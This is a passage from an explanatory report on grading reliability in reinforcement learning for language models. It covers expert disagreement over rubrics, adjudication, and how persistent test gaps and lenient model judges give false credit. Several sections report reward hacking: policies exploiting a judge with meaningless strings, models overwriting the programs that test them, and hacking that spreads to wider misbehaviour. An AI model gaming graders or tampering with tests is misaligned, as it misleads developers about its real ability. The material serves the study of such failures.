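Suppose the vendor asks a second doctor to write her own rubric for the paracetamol question without seeing the first. The two doctors may choose different criteria. The second might want the answer to mention liver disease, for example, and see no need for advice about a persistent headache. They may also choose the same criterion but weight it differently, or agree on both and still reach different verdicts about the same answer. If an answer says "check the labels of your other medicines", one doctor could accept this as a warning that other remedies may contain paracetamol, while the other rejects it because it never names the drug.

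A disagreement about weights can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose one answer states the interval between doses but doesn't warn about other remedies, a second includes the warning but not the interval, and the two are otherwise equal. One doctor weights the interval 3 and the warning 1, and another doctor does the opposite. If these two answers form a GRPO group, the first doctor's rubric gives the answer with the interval an advantage of +1 and the other −1, and the second doctor's rubric swaps them. If the vendor averages the weights, both criteria are worth 2, the answers tie, and the policy learns nothing from them.

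Experts' verdicts are the easiest thing to compare, because researchers only have to give two experts the same criterion and the same answer. But two experts who agree on every verdict might still write very different rubrics.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can be misleading when most verdicts are the same, because two graders who mark nearly everything as met will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

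$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall share of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. Like the Fleiss' kappa reported for ProfBench, the statistic is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of 200 criteria as met and agree on 85% of them:

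| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: met | 165 | 15 |
| First grader: not met | 15 | 5 |

By chance, they would both say "met" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "not met" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so $p_e$ is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is so low because the second grader agrees on only five of the 20 criteria that the first marks as not met, as the table shows. If each grader had marked half the criteria as met and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70.

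Two measures of agreement can give very different results for the same grades. In *Exposía* (2026), people used rubrics to grade students' research proposals. Their average agreement was 0.787 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but only 0.198 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. For language quality, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.10. A vendor that reported only the higher number could make weak agreement look strong. But kappa can also be low when nearly all the answers are good, because the graders then have few failures to agree about. A buyer therefore needs both numbers, along with the share of criteria that each grader marked as met.

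### What four expert-built benchmarks measured

HealthBench has the largest public collection of repeated verdicts among the four. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one criterion with one answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", two random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.37.

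*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of expert agreement on a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Experts who hadn't written a task checked whether each of its criteria was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and endorsed 93.9% of them. Two experts also graded two models' answers to 101 tasks, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.589. So experts can approve nearly all the criteria and still often disagree about whether an answer meets them.

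PRBench has about 18 criteria per task, so even with 93.9% of criteria accepted, about two-thirds of its rubrics would contain at least one rejected criterion if the rejections were spread at random.

ProfBench's kappa of 0.91 also measures agreement on verdicts, meaning whether a response met a criterion. Its rubric writers judged that the three models they graded met between 45% and 52% of the criteria, so chance agreement is close to 50% and raw agreement must have been about 96%.

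GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, gives its expert graders no rubric. The experts compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by professionals and some by models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). A grader's score is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, defined as one minus the difference between their scores, averaged 70.8%. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%. Each expert decides what to look for and how much it matters, so they probably disagreed about criteria and weights as well as verdicts.

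| Benchmark | What the experts compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Verdicts on the same criterion and answer | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
| PRBench | Verdicts on the same criterion and answer | Kappa 0.589 |
| PRBench | Whether someone else's criterion is valid | 93.9% endorsed |
| ProfBench | Verdicts on the same criterion and answer | Kappa 0.912 |
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% |

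The wording of the criteria may explain some of the gap between HealthBench and ProfBench. Many ProfBench criteria require a particular fact or result, such as a pH of 9.05 with a tolerance of 0.05. Language models classified about 70% of the HealthBench criteria in the analysis as normative, meaning they require a value judgement. But Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion accounted for at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation came from the particular case, so rewriting HealthBench's criteria might not reduce disagreement much.

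### Would two experts write the same rubric?

That question cannot be answered from these figures. Endorsing a finished criterion is easier than thinking of it, and a reviewer who starts from someone else's draft may not notice what is missing.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much scores depend on the choice of rubric, using rubrics written by a language model. The model wrote three rubrics independently for each coding task, and a judge scored the same 400 patches five times with each rubric. The rubrics were very similar overall, with about 10.4 criteria each and almost the same distribution of weight among broad categories. But a patch's average score varied about four times as much between rubrics (standard deviation 0.081) as it did when the judge reused the same rubric (0.020).

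A rubric that was only stricter would do no harm under GRPO, because every rollout would lose the same amount. In this experiment, the rankings of patches also changed. Averaged over 77 tasks, all three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating better patches from worse ones, but their success on individual tasks correlated only moderately, between 0.58 and 0.74. Checking only the average would miss these differences, which matter because the policy trains on one task at a time. The experiment doesn't show how much human experts would disagree. Their training is more varied than that of repeated runs of one model, but they might also recognise the essential points more reliably.

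Rubric writers can also differ in the weights they assign. Akyürek and colleagues had writers choose one of six levels of importance, from critically detrimental to critically important, before picking a number between −10 and 10. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts used their own judgement to choose weights from 1 to 10, with no rule about how many criteria could receive high weights. Named levels should discourage arbitrary numbers, but two lawyers can still disagree about whether a missing deadline is critical.

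A vendor could measure this disagreement with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) used it to compare the weights thesis supervisors gave to marking criteria. If two experts give a criterion weights of 1 and 3, the coefficient is 0.5. For weights of 8 and 10, which are also 2 apart, it is 0.11.

### Ways to settle disagreements

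A vendor can hire a second writer who doesn't see the first rubric. This is the most direct way to find criteria that the first writer forgot, but it nearly doubles the cost of writing. ResearchRubrics, where reviewers could see the drafts, already took more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each. Someone must also merge the two rubrics. Keeping every criterion counts some requirements twice, while keeping only the shared ones discards the criteria that the first writer forgot.

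Blind review takes less work than blind writing. For OpenAI, for example, five engineers examined each suspect SWE-Bench Pro task and formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. This keeps the earlier judgement from influencing the reviewer, though the reviewer still starts from a finished task.

Majority voting works better for deciding whether a response meets a criterion than for choosing the criteria, because voters need to be answering the same question. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time, at three times the cost of one grader. HealthBench has a median of two graders per case, so most of its disagreements are ties that a majority vote can't settle.

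Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders would be cheaper but may do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician gave them, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. They found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases assigned.

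Many projects rely on senior reviewers. For *Xpertbench*, at least one other expert from the same field reviewed every rubric, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks. Errors in the other 70% would survive the senior check unless its findings led to wider changes. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Patwardhan and colleagues promoted writers to reviewer if their tasks were consistently good, and promoted the best reviewers to lead reviewer. This probably makes the work more consistent, but it also selects people who share the researchers' idea of a good task. Neither account shows how many errors the reviews removed.

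Escalation saves money by sending only disputed items to a third expert. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes its use with experts answering questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. The first two experts agreed on 326 of 500 items. An adjudicator settled 143 more, and the team excluded the remaining 31, nearly all because neither expert gave an answer. The adjudicator was needed for about 29% of the items, so the procedure took roughly 2.3 expert readings per item, instead of three if a third expert had read them all.

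About three-quarters of the 143 settled disputes were over equivalent answers or differences that didn't matter clinically, and 12 (8.4%) were clinically significant. The experts were answering questions rather than applying a rubric, but the result suggests that clearer rules about which differences to ignore could save much of an adjudicator's time.

A vendor would save even more if it could predict which verdicts experts would dispute and pay for a second opinion only on those. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict these disputes from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best predictor scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so for material like HealthBench, the vendor would still have to pay for two opinions on every verdict.

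### When experts agree on a mistake

All these procedures favor answers that graders agree on, whether or not those answers are correct. If three graders share a misconception, asking all three won't correct it. Voting can even make errors more common. On a question that only 40% of experts answer correctly, a majority of three independent graders is right about 35% of the time.

Careful recruitment can make shared misconceptions more likely. ProfBench generally required its finance specialists to have worked for two years at a major bank. Its consultants needed two years at one of a short list of large firms, or four years at another consulting firm. The people who regraded the verdicts had the same kind of expertise as the original graders. If these employers all teach the same questionable method, both groups will agree on it.

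One way to check a panel's judgment is to give it some criteria it should reject. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has five simulated experts propose a task's aims and rate how well each criterion serves those aims. The criteria include decoys, including some from a neighbouring field and generic statements about quality. If the panel rates the decoys almost as highly as the real criteria, its approval is weak evidence that a criterion is good.

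A vendor could test human reviewers in the same way, perhaps by adding a decoy line to the paracetamol rubric that allows 6 g a day. This would show whether the reviewers were paying attention and knew the usual limit. It wouldn't reveal a misconception the reviewers shared with whoever wrote the decoy. To find that, the vendor would need evidence from outside the panel, such as a clinical guideline or the opinion of a specialist with different training.

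### Why contested criteria may be worth keeping

Removing every criterion that experts dispute would raise the agreement figures, but those criteria may be the ones that require the most judgement. The graders in *Exposía* agreed least about content, such as a proposal's motivation and methodology.

*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar pattern when two model judges applied criteria written by experienced AI researchers to reports from three research systems. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of their verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering them in depth. Suppose half of a rubric's criteria are about critical analysis and half are about listing or depth, and its writer removes any criterion on which the judges disagree for at least one of three reports. If the disagreements are independent, critical analysis falls to about 38% of the rubric.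 Rubrics already give most of their weight to including things, so this filter would push the policy further towards long lists.

A vendor can often repair a disputed criterion instead of deleting it. If two lawyers disagree about whether an answer "explains the main risk", the writer can name the risk in the criterion. If experts still disagree after the repair, the vendor could keep the criterion at a lower weight. This would give the policy some incentive to attempt the harder part of the task, but it would also add noise to the reward.

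### Legitimate differences of practice

Sometimes both experts are right. Some US packs of paracetamol (called acetaminophen there) list a daily maximum of 3 g, while the doctor's rubric uses 4 g. If British and American doctors voted on the limit, the result would depend mostly on which country the vendor had recruited from. It would be better to name the country in the prompt, or to accept any limit that is standard somewhere and safe for the patient described.

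Task writers for PRBench were encouraged to include hints about the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, physicians wrote criteria for each case with reference to guidelines and local practice, and combined them with shared criteria on matters such as safety and communication. A policy trained on such tasks could learn to adapt its advice to the setting, whereas a compromise between two countries' rules might be wrong in both.

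Disagreement that looks like a legitimate difference of opinion can come from missing information. For part of the HealthBench data, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each prompt. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

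This supports adding the missing facts to a prompt before asking experts to settle their differences. But the benefit may be modest, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Do adjudicated rubrics train better models?

The closest evidence comes from rubrics written by language models. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote 20 to 30 criteria for each of 5,166 prompts, most of them medical. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria that meant the same thing. The team kept only criteria that all three writers had proposed in some form, up to ten per prompt, and added two general criteria on accuracy and appropriateness. In a blinded comparison, two medical experts rated the resulting rubrics as more clinically relevant than rubrics written by a single model.

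The team then trained copies of the same small model on the shared criteria and on each writer's own rubrics. In the table, the medical average covers six tests, including HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The general average covers three tests, including one that measures how well the model follows instructions.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | General average | Following instructions |
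|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.3 | 46.0 | 70.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 48.9 | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 80.6 |
| Criteria shared by all three | 32.7 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 45.3 |

The model trained on the shared criteria had the best result on HealthBench-Hard by almost seven points. But it averaged 52.6 on the other five medical tests, compared with 52.2 to 54.0 for the models trained on a single writer's rubrics, and its ability to follow instructions fell sharply. The full ConRub-Med method, which changes the scoring and compares answers directly when a whole group ties, raised the instruction-following score to 74.7 and the HealthBench-Hard score to 39.0. These changes affect how the training uses the rubrics, not how the writers reach agreement.

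The fourth model also screened the shared criteria for errors, so that screening, rather than agreement, may explain the gain on HealthBench-Hard. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could also be due to chance. The experiment shows that a consensus filter can improve one medical score while damaging other abilities, which is a reason to test a filtered rubric on tasks besides the one it was written for.

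It doesn't show what adjudication between human experts would achieve. A direct test would be to train one copy of a policy on experts' rubrics from before adjudication and another copy on the rubrics from after, then have other experts compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. A vendor that keeps its writers' first drafts already has both sets of rubrics.

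## What training does with a test that makes the same error every time

Doctors who grade borderline answers are sometimes too strict and sometimes too generous, so part of their error cancels out over many rollouts. The error from a gap in a set of unit tests doesn't cancel out, because it is in the same direction every time. For example, the contractor who asked for the second-largest distinct number in a list wrote no test in which the largest number appears more than once. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-last item gives the wrong answer for such lists, but it passes the tests every time the policy writes it.

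An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the work is right or wrong. Every wrong program then has the same chance of passing, independently for each rollout. An error is persistent, or systematic, if it depends on the task or on something in the work, as the error from the missing test does. Two graders with the same error rate can have very different effects on training if one makes random errors and the other makes persistent ones.

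### Why correct answers survive random errors

Let $t$ be the share of correct programs that pass (the true-positive rate) and $f$ the share of wrong programs that pass (the false-positive rate). If a fraction $a$ of the policy's programs are correct, the average reward is $at+(1-a)f$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which leaves these expected values:

$$\text{correct: } (1-a)(t-f) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -a(t-f)$$

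The expected reward is therefore $t-f$ higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. This difference is called Youden's index, or $J$. If a grader passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the difference in the final advantages is $J/\sigma$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this lead affects a whole training run. In their simplified model, correct answers take over if $J$ is positive, wrong answers take over if it is negative, and the policy drifts if it is zero. As long as $J$ is positive, errors only slow training. Training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The team tested the prediction by randomly corrupting rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter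 model to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning means a worse model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that with $J$ at 0.3, the model in this experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Many developers also penalize a policy for drifting away from the original model, and this penalty can keep the policy below full accuracy however long training lasts.

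### The same error rate, concentrated on one program

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the second-largest-number task. One program removes duplicates and is correct, three wrongly return the second-last item of the sorted list but pass, and four contain other mistakes and fail. Half the group passes, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1, and three of the four are wrong, so three quarters of the positive advantage goes to wrong code.

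A grader that makes random errors could produce the same scores by passing three of the seven wrong programs by luck. In the next such group, it would probably pass a different three. Over many groups, each wrong program would pass three times in seven, for an average advantage of 3/7 − 4/7, or −0.14.

| Programs in the group | Average advantage, random errors | Advantage, missing test |
|---|---|---|
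| One that removes duplicates (correct) | +1 | +1 |
| Three that return the second-last item | −0.14 each | +1 each |
| Four with other mistakes | −0.14 each | −1 each |

With random errors, the correct program leads every wrong one by 1.14, which matches $J/\sigma$ with $J = 1 - 3/7 = 0.57$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The grader with the missing test has the same $J$, but it gives the correct program no lead over the one that returns the second-to-last item. Measuring the average error rate would not distinguish the two graders.

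The model of Rad and colleagues also predicts that when several approaches all earn full reward, the one most common at the start spreads until it replaces the others. The team was describing different correct solutions, but a faulty program that always passes earns the same reward, so the same equations would predict that the second-last-item program, which starts three times as common as the correct one, eventually replaces it. This extrapolates from a simplified model, and the replacement would require many rounds of training on the same or similar tasks.

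### Experiments with random noise

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately corrupted the results of MBPP's crowd-written tests. All three work at Handshake AI, part of the data vendor. In their main series, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups, choosing again each time the model returned to a task.

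With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score in two late evaluations stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached without noise. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial from 40% upward. These losses are uncertain because the team ran each setting only three to six times. At 20%, the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise because it simply turns every advantage in the group around. If 20% of groups push the wrong way as hard as the other 80% push the right way, 60% of the correct push remains. Noise that affects individual rollouts changes their order within the group, and it appeared to do more harm at the same rate:

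| Source of the error | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 4 |
| All results reversed in 10% of groups | 89.1% | 6 |
| All results reversed for 10% of rollouts | 86.4% | 2 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 85.4% | 2 |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge predicts the results | 87.1% | 1 |
| A 4-billion-parameter judge predicts the results | 70.4% | 1 |

The judges read the code and predicted which tests it would pass, so their errors could depend on what the policy wrote. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after the policy's score on the real tests began to fall. This would be expected if the policy were exploiting the judge, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause. They also say that their random noise does not represent a grader's persistent blind spots.

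Tolerance varies between models too. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards, perhaps because it had already seen the questions. High tolerance in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that other models are tolerant.

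*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that errors in ordinary checkers tend to occur together within a group of rollouts, contrary to the theory's assumption that they are independent. Part of this pattern may arise because some prompts are harder than others. Taking a majority vote among more graders would not remove the dependence, which is between rollouts rather than between graders.

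### Planted errors that earn credit on every task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted persistent errors in an otherwise perfect grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With correct grading, the accuracy of their two models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 training steps. Moderate random grading errors slowed this improvement but barely changed the final accuracy.

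In one series, the grader gave full credit to any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report in their review that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under correct grading. The models learned whole patterns of behaviour along with the words. They followed "Certainly" with ordinary and mostly correct working, but followed "python" with a block of code and a made-up result.

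The team measured this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect grader. Common triggers led to a plateau when their conditional advantage was positive, and to collapse when it was negative, because the reward then reinforced behaviour that made answers worse. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out, because correct answers earned reward more reliably before the trigger could spread.

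The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm the model. One version accepted any answer within a set percentage of the true sum. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, and accuracy stopped improving. Another version accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum. It made fewer errors at first, yet the models trained on it did worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. A contractor who writes a test with a generous tolerance risks stalling accuracy in the same way.

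Persistent false negatives did less harm. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. They also picked up a pointless habit, much as a coding model might learn to use the function name that an overly strict test requires.

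Using the perfect grader at one training step in ten largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct working.

In these experiments, a single trigger earned credit on all 32,000 problems the model saw. Gaps in unit tests usually differ from task to task, so a model gets far less practice at exploiting any one of them.

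### An experiment with MBPP's own tests

Zhang's experiment of July 2026 used gaps that MBPP's crowdworkers had accidentally left in its tests. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 tasks with the same settings, and rewarded one copy using the original tests and the other using only the extra machine-generated tests in MBPP+. Both arms ran for 400 steps with groups of eight rollouts, and Zhang repeated them with five random seeds.

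The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. Language models ran the analyses and drafted the paper, but Zhang ruled on disputed programs.

Zhang used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 tasks that the main model hadn't trained on. The arm with the better tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). But during training, the arm with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward. A developer who judged progress by the reward would have credited that arm with an improvement that it didn't show on new tasks.

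Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points from the weak tests would be acceptable, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. But training raised the main model's scores on new tasks by only about two points in total, so a loss of 0.75 would still be about a third of the gain. Zhang also found no consistent harm on new tasks whose original tests had known gaps, where one would most expect it. On those tasks, the better-tested arm was 1.60 points ahead with the main model but 1.39 points behind with the deepseek model.

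### What the false credit rewarded

Across the five runs, 2,821 of the main model's rewarded programs, about 15%, passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Errors in the extra tests spoiled two early attempts to check a small sample of these programs, so Zhang classified all 2,821 using written rules.

Of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, 1,342, or 47.57%, were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. By this count, about 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong. Because the cases cluster in a limited number of tasks, the 47.57% could be as low as 36% or as high as 60%. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

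An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would get the most false credit. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. With the main model, the rank correlation between this share and the false credit on the same task during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two put the tasks in the same order. Task difficulty explained almost none of this correlation. The correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

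The audit flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those, 45.9% of the main model's rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Sixteen samples can still miss a rare error, and the training rollouts later exposed gaps in 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean. The method also requires a second, much larger set of tests, which a vendor with a new task usually won't have.

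### Selection without learned exploitation

Zhang's evidence suggests that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to look for gaps in the tests. False passes made up 14.5% of the main model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. This share should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the tests.

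The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 tasks on which false passes kept recurring. On nine of them, programs from the untrained models that passed the original tests produced the typical wrong output at least as often as programs from the trained models. On the task with the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single passing program. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

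The training signal favoured wrong code in some groups. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, and those programs received all the positive advantage. On the tasks with the worst gaps, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained a program that passed both sets of tests. Any such program earned the same reward as the false passes in its group, so GRPO gave them the same advantage.

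Zhang then reran the deepseek and Llama experiments for 800 steps, with three seeds each. False passes did not become more common relative to other passes in either experiment. The deepseek result is fairly strong evidence against growth over that period, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

These findings apply to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that write short programs. The runs also gave the policy few chances to learn any one gap in the tests. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts in a 400-step run, or roughly three groups of eight per task. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that a common faulty program would need many more rounds than that to displace a correct one.

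Better tests may matter more for larger models on harder problems. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), a separate team led from Ant Group, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on competition problems that already had about 100 machine-generated tests each. They had a language model write nearly correct programs and then write tests that those programs would fail. Training on the improved tests raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 65.4% to 67.8%. Training on tests from two other automated methods gave scores of 65.3% and 65.8%, so what the new tests checked apparently mattered more than their number.

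*The Verification Horizon* also reports that removing tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests before training improved scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. That comparison mixes strict tests with weak ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of false credit.

### When a policy learns to cheat

Zhang contrasts the MBPP result with work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that hacking learned in coding environments spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The two findings are compatible because the MBPP models earned false credit for honest mistakes, whereas a policy that tampers with its tests earns reward by avoiding the task. Zhang suggests that cheating is what carries over to other behaviour, though the MBPP experiment did not test this.

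Training also reinforces a trick more often when it works on more tasks. If the policy can overwrite the test files, the same few commands succeed on every task, and each success reinforces them. Egashira's trigger words likewise worked on every task. But knowing that one MBPP task lacks a test for repeated numbers doesn't help with the next task, which has a different gap or none.

Training can reinforce a hack only if the policy sometimes produces it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then had six models imitate transcripts, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of these models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A developer who trains a model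 to imitate transcripts from a vendor's environments could include such examples without noticing.

None of these experiments used contractors' tests, but they suggest that a vendor should count how many tasks share each error as well as how many errors there are. A missing leap-year test affects one hotel-booking task, but if an engineer copies a faulty grading script into 500 environments, a policy that learns to exploit the fault in one can earn undeserved credit in all the rest.

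## How a model judge enlarges rubric flaws during training

When a policy trains on a rubric, undeserved credit can come from the rubric or from the judge. Under the doctor's original paracetamol rubric, even a perfect judge would give full marks to an answer with a dangerous dose. A lenient judge may also give undeserved credit when the rubric is sound. For example, if a criterion asks for a warning about liver damage, the judge may mark it as met by an answer that says only that too much paracetamol "can make you ill".

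Loose rubric wording leaves a judge more room for error. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and refined the wording of general rubrics that a program had derived from people's choices between answers. This cut the share of exploitative answers that scored highly from 46.4% to 36.0%.

### How selection favours undeserved credit

Suppose that eight answers to the same prompt all fail the same ten criteria, and that the judge wrongly credits each unmet criterion 10% of the time, independently. An answer then receives one false credit on average. The chance that a particular answer receives three or more is

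$$P(X\ge 3)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.07$$

The chance that at least one of the eight does is $1-(1-0.07)^8$, or about 44%. In a group of sixteen it is 69%. For example, the eight answers might receive 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 false credits. If the criteria have equal weights, the mean and the standard deviation are both one credit, so GRPO gives the answer with three false credits an advantage of +2, although it is no better than the rest.

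Random errors like these mainly slow learning, but the harm is greater if the chance of a false credit depends on how the policy writes. Suppose answers that mention many topics in general terms earn false credit on 20% of unmet criteria. They average two false credits, and 32% get three or more, compared with 7% of the others, so training pushes the policy toward general wording.

A judge's biases are also the same on every prompt, unlike the gaps in MBPP's tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that consistently overrate code with tidy names and comments. In one case, a judge gave a software package 4 out of 5, while a person gave it 2.

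In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. For each meaningless string, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it as a correct answer. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with a reference and did not use rubrics. Some accepted a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote such strings, so the team first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first string to take over had the highest product in all 12 of those runs, but was the string the judge accepted most often in only six.

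A string that appears in 1% of 256 answers and passes 60% of the time receives about 1.5 rewards per training step. In the main runs, no string that started below 1.9 rewards per step became a habit within 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly credited answer is often the only one rewarded in its group and therefore gets a large advantage.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

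In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the most detailed experiment on this problem with rubrics. The training rubrics came from RubricHub and were all written by language models, so the results don't measure contractors' work. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on each of two subjects, medicine and science. All other training settings were the same.

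To choose the judges, the team had candidate models and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the untrained model's answers, then compared each candidate's grades with the panel's majority verdicts. The team chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

| Judge | Medicine: false credit | Medicine: withheld credit | Science: false credit | Science: withheld credit |
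|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used) | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

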